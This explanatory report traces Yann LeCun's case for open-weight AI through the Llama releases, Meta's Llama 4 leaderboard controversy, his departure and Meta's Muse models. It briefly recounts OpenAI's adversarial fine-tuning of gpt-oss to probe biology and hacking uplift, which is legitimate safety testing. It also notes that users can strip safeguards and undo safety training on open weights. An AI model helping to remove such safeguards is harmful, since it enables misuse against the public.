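At VivaTech in June 2026, LeCun said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", and compared people who wanted to block AI to those who had resisted the printing press. At the same fair, he took the same position on Anthropic's own models, condemning the US government for blocking foreigners' access to two of them. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). But the printing press comparison depends on his view that language models spread knowledge and do not generate it, which is hard to reconcile with models that find new proofs.

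The argument became more pressing in July, when a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia organised a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Microsoft and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Google joined a few days later, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says he has "never advocated" a ban in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

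Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. *Anthropic Rejects Open-Weight AI Ban, Focuses on Safety* (2026), from the news agency ANI, lists three other measures he asked for: tighter controls on chip exports, mandatory safety testing for powerful models whether open or closed, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic argued that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.

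LeCun's charge is therefore false if he meant a general ban, but it is closer to the truth for the most capable models. A strong open-weight model will probably fail any mandatory test that requires safeguards to withstand determined misuse, because users can remove the safeguards. Advocates of open models also warned that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict independently developed models. Masnick made the complaint more bluntly in his headline, writing that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

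### How much harm have open weights added?

Criminals could send spam and write fake letters long before Llama, and they can also misuse closed models. The useful measure is therefore marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Warner gave an early argument that this added harm could be large, telling LeCun that people had always manipulated markets but that AI would let them do it at "almost unlimited volume".

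Scammers did use AI for the spam and phishing that senators predicted in 2023, but there is little evidence that Llama made much difference. A fraudster can also get a convincing email from a closed chatbot by disguising its purpose. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the research in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found too little of it to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. That finding is weaker than LeCun's statement that the harm "has not materialized", particularly since a model on a private computer leaves no records for anyone to study.

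The harm is clearer for open image models. Blumenthal told the July 2023 hearing that a group had made a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, specifically to produce sexual images of people without their consent. The makers of closed image generators could block such requests, so in this case open release gave people something they could not easily get elsewhere.

In November 2024, Reuters reported the best-known misuse of Llama. Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a tool for military questions and intelligence work. Warner had raised the possibility of such use at the September 2023 hearing. Meta's use policy forbade it, but Meta had no practical way to stop it. The added risk was probably small, because the model was already outdated and Chinese companies had capable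 models of their own. But the case is evidence that the licence did not restrain anyone who chose to ignore it.

OpenAI ran the most direct test in August 2025, before it released an open-weight model called gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking, to see what a well-equipped attacker might achieve. The trained model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than the open models already available. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk.

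Under this method, every release can pass the test while the total danger keeps growing, because each new open model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. A developer can also argue that its model adds no danger beyond a rival's, and the rival can argue the same.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Amodei's forecast of two to three years was therefore roughly right about what models might be able to do, although no large biological attack using AI is publicly known. The safeguards work only while the company controls the model. Kimi K3 was close to the American frontier by July 2026, so open-weight models were approaching the capabilities that had led closed companies to add safeguards.

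## Later Llama models, his departure and Meta's changes of course (2024 to 2026)

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, with models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. In July it released Llama 3.1, which added a model with 405 billion. With that model, Meta almost caught up with the companies that did not release their models' weights. LeCun promoted the Llama 3 and 3.1 models in public but did not build them.

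### Llama 3.1 against the closed models

By a common estimate, training a model takes six operations per weight per token. Meta trained the largest model, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the series, gives the same total, almost 50 times the figure for the largest Llama 2. At two bytes each, the weights fill 810 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary home computer, so the release most benefited companies and universities with their own servers, and businesses that rented out access to the model.

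| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

The paper compares the models on 16 tests. Llama beat the older GPT-4 on 14 of them. It won nine and lost seven against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, and won eight and lost six against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often by less than a point. A year earlier, the largest Llama 2 had trailed GPT-4 by 17.5 points on MMLU. Llama now trailed the best model in the table by 2.6 points on MMLU, but by 8.3 on the harder GPQA.

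Zuckerberg published an essay with Llama 3.1 in which he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", because it would spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of a few companies' hands. He also predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. But *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) notes that he said on a podcast the same year as the essay that open release might stop being safe if the models' capabilities changed significantly.

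By March 2025, Meta was reporting a billion downloads of Llama and models derived from it. There were fewer users than downloads, since one company's automated systems can download the same files many times, but the figure still shows that the demand LeCun had described after the first leak was real.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Scout has 109 billion weights and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only about 17 billion per token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but did not release it.

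In its announcement, Meta advertised a score that put Maverick second on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on visitors' votes. Visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. But Meta had submitted an "experimental" version of Maverick tuned for conversation, which it mentioned in small print, and the weights it offered for download were different. When the organisers added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. They said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

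Maverick also did badly on tests that did not depend on votes. It solved about 16 per cent of the problems in a programming test run by the makers of Aider, a coding tool, while the latest version of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved about 55 per cent. A year later, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the whole Llama family's reception among users and on independent rankings "middling".

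Some critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the test questions. Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, denied this and blamed the uneven results on early problems at the services running the models. LeCun, who did not lead the team, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both men could be right, because choosing a different version for each test is misleading even if no version was trained on the questions.

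*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. It counted 27 private Meta models in a single month before Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many scores tends to overstate a model's quality, because each score is partly luck. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

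Meta's versions probably differed in quality, so some of the gain would have come from finding a model that people really preferred. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this and tested the effect by submitting private versions themselves. They found that Chatbot Arena generally favoured closed models, which appeared in more of its comparisons and so gave their makers more data. Meta thus benefited from private testing on a site that put most other open-weight developers at a disadvantage.

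### Why LeCun left

LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". Joelle Pineau, LeCun's ally in the argument over Llama 2, left Meta in May 2025. In June the company hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of the data company Scale AI, in a deal worth about $14 billion. Wang took charge of Meta's most advanced models and became LeCun's boss. The Decoder quotes LeCun calling him "inexperienced" and saying, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

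That autumn, Meta began requiring FAIR's researchers to submit their papers for additional review before publishing them. According to The Information, the company wanted FAIR to do more for its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. LeCun had argued in 2023 that openness would help Meta catch up. The new rule also affected one of the conditions he had set when he joined in 2013, that the laboratory would publish its results. In September he told colleagues that perhaps he should quit as chief scientist.

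*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round. It is building "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves from video and other data so that they can predict what will happen and plan actions. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, the chief executive, runs the company day to day.

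LeCun's stated reasons for leaving were mostly about research. He considered language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people at everything, and described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". He said that FAIR had produced "really cool stuff" but that the product teams had chosen safe, proven methods. He also said that staying had become "politically difficult".

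LeCun's account of the product teams warrants some caution because he was starting a company based on the ideas he says Meta neglected. The closed models that beat Llama 4 were also language models, so its failure is poor evidence that Meta had picked the wrong kind of AI. His complaints about the publishing review and his new boss do not depend on whether it had.

### Meta closes its best model

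Zuckerberg began to retreat from open release while LeCun was still at Meta. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". La Télé's *IA : Zuckerberg défend les modèles ouverts face à la Chine* (2026), a Swiss news agency report, dates the actual change of policy to the end of 2025 and says it followed disappointing results.

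On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, without its weights. It powered Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners could use it in their software. Fortune (2026) therefore called it "even more proprietary" than the closed models Meta's rivals sold. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Muse Spark led on some health and image tests but was weaker at coding. Zuckerberg said that some later Muse models would be open.

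Safety may have played a part, but Meta also had a new commercial reason to withhold the weights. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that free release cost Meta little because it did not sell access to its models. By 2026 it wanted to sell access, as Griffin and Wagner (2026) explain in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. It also had more costs to recover, since its expected capital spending for the year was as much as $145 billion, nearly double the 2025 figure, according to Japan Today's *Meta releases new AI model as Zuckerberg lays out vision*.

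### The partial return

Meta released weights again on 10 August 2026, with a model called Muse Glimmer that it had distilled from the larger Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, slightly fewer than the second-largest LLaMA of 2023, and can run on a laptop. Hugging Face welcomed it as open source in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and its Apache 2.0 licence removes the limits on use that the Open Source Initiative had objected to in Llama. But Griffin and Wagner note that Meta did not provide everything used to make it, so "open weights" is still the more accurate term.

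Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. He mainly argued, as LeCun had to Senator Ossoff in 2023, that it is dangerous for a few institutions to control AI. He told Axios he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). He accepted that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so he proposed that companies give the US government early access to models during training. Under his proposal, the government could not block a release, and no rule should delay one "even by a month".

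He also defended distillation in an essay quoted by ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), writing, "You can learn from anything you can observe." That principle suits Meta, whose rivals have better models to learn from, but it would also protect much smaller developers.

Alongside the essay, Meta promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its best model, "in coming weeks". It did so on 15 October, just over nine weeks later. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta says it can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per weight, the model would need about 1,600 gigabytes, so the desktop version must store the weights in a more compressed form.

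Muse Spark 1.2's terms are stricter than Muse Glimmer's. Meta wrote its own licence, whose "limited commercial terms" let "many developers", though evidently not all, use the model for free. The release also leaves out Meta's newest work. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's PyTorch team, mentions a Muse Spark 1.3 built on the same base model.

The PyTorch team also says Meta gave the open version extra safety training, because users would run it without the filters that surround the model on Meta's servers. The same post advertises tools for fine-tuning the model, which people could use to undo that training. Meta said the model had met its safety thresholds, and it published detailed results, but the full evaluation report was still to come. It would have been better to publish that report first, so that outside experts could look for flaws in the tests before the release.

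Zuckerberg had promised in August that Meta's board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention the board. LeCun does not seem to have commented publicly on either release.

### Did the open platform win?

LeCun's May 2023 prediction that the winning platform would be the open one has not come true so far. As of December 2026, the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep the weights of their best models private. Nolan (2026) notes in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that these companies have also earned more from selling access than Meta did from Llama. Llama, the open platform LeCun was defending, appears to be heading for retirement.

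But LeCun gave no date, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. Open-weight models can also succeed without being the best, because many businesses need a model that is cheap, private and good enough. LeCun has become a little more cautious. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that he told the United Nations in June 2026 that an international open-source effort "could actually surpass the proprietary systems".

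LeCun also argued in 2023 that openness would keep the United States ahead. The country is still ahead, but mainly because of closed models. He has since said that the best open models are Chinese. According to La Télé, DeepSeek and Alibaba have led in open models since 2025. Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open model.

People who favour closed models can take this as evidence that openness helped China catch up. Chinese companies did use Llama. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released versions of Llama trained on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. But DeepSeek had trained R1's underlying model from scratch, so the Llama weights do not explain its best work. Meta's published methods and free software probably helped, as they helped developers everywhere.

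LeCun drew a different conclusion from DeepSeek's success, writing that month that people who thought China was overtaking the United States were misreading it and that "open source models are surpassing proprietary ones". He was right that a company could get close to the frontier while giving its weights away, but "surpassing" was premature. Meta also lost its lead in open models before it stopped releasing its best models openly. Llama 4 was already behind DeepSeek's models when Meta released it openly, a year before the closed Muse Spark. This does not fit well with a related defence of LeCun's forecast, that the United States lost its lead in open models because American companies stopped releasing their best ones.

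In July 2026, after Kimi K3 brought Chinese open models close to the American frontier, people argued over whether giving models away was "dumping". In trade law, a company dumps goods when it sells them abroad for less than it charges at home or less than they cost to make. David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, raised an objection about training cost. The answer depends on whether the cost of making a model includes training, which is expensive, or only copying the weights, which costs almost nothing.

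If training costs count, Meta was dumping too. It used about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost $60 million to $90 million at $2 to $3 an hour, and then gave the model away. The usual fear about dumping is that the seller will raise prices once its competitors have gone. A company can't raise the price of weights people already have, but it can keep its next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Countries that rely on free Chinese models face the same risk.

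To address this dependence, LeCun is developing Project Tapestry with the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded in 2023. Countries and institutions would each train a shared model on their own texts and exchange only the resulting weights. No single company would decide whether to release the next version. Together, the partners would still need to find enough computing power and agree on how to combine their work. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each partner would have to send 810 gigabytes in every full exchange of weights, unless it compressed the files or sent only some of the changes.
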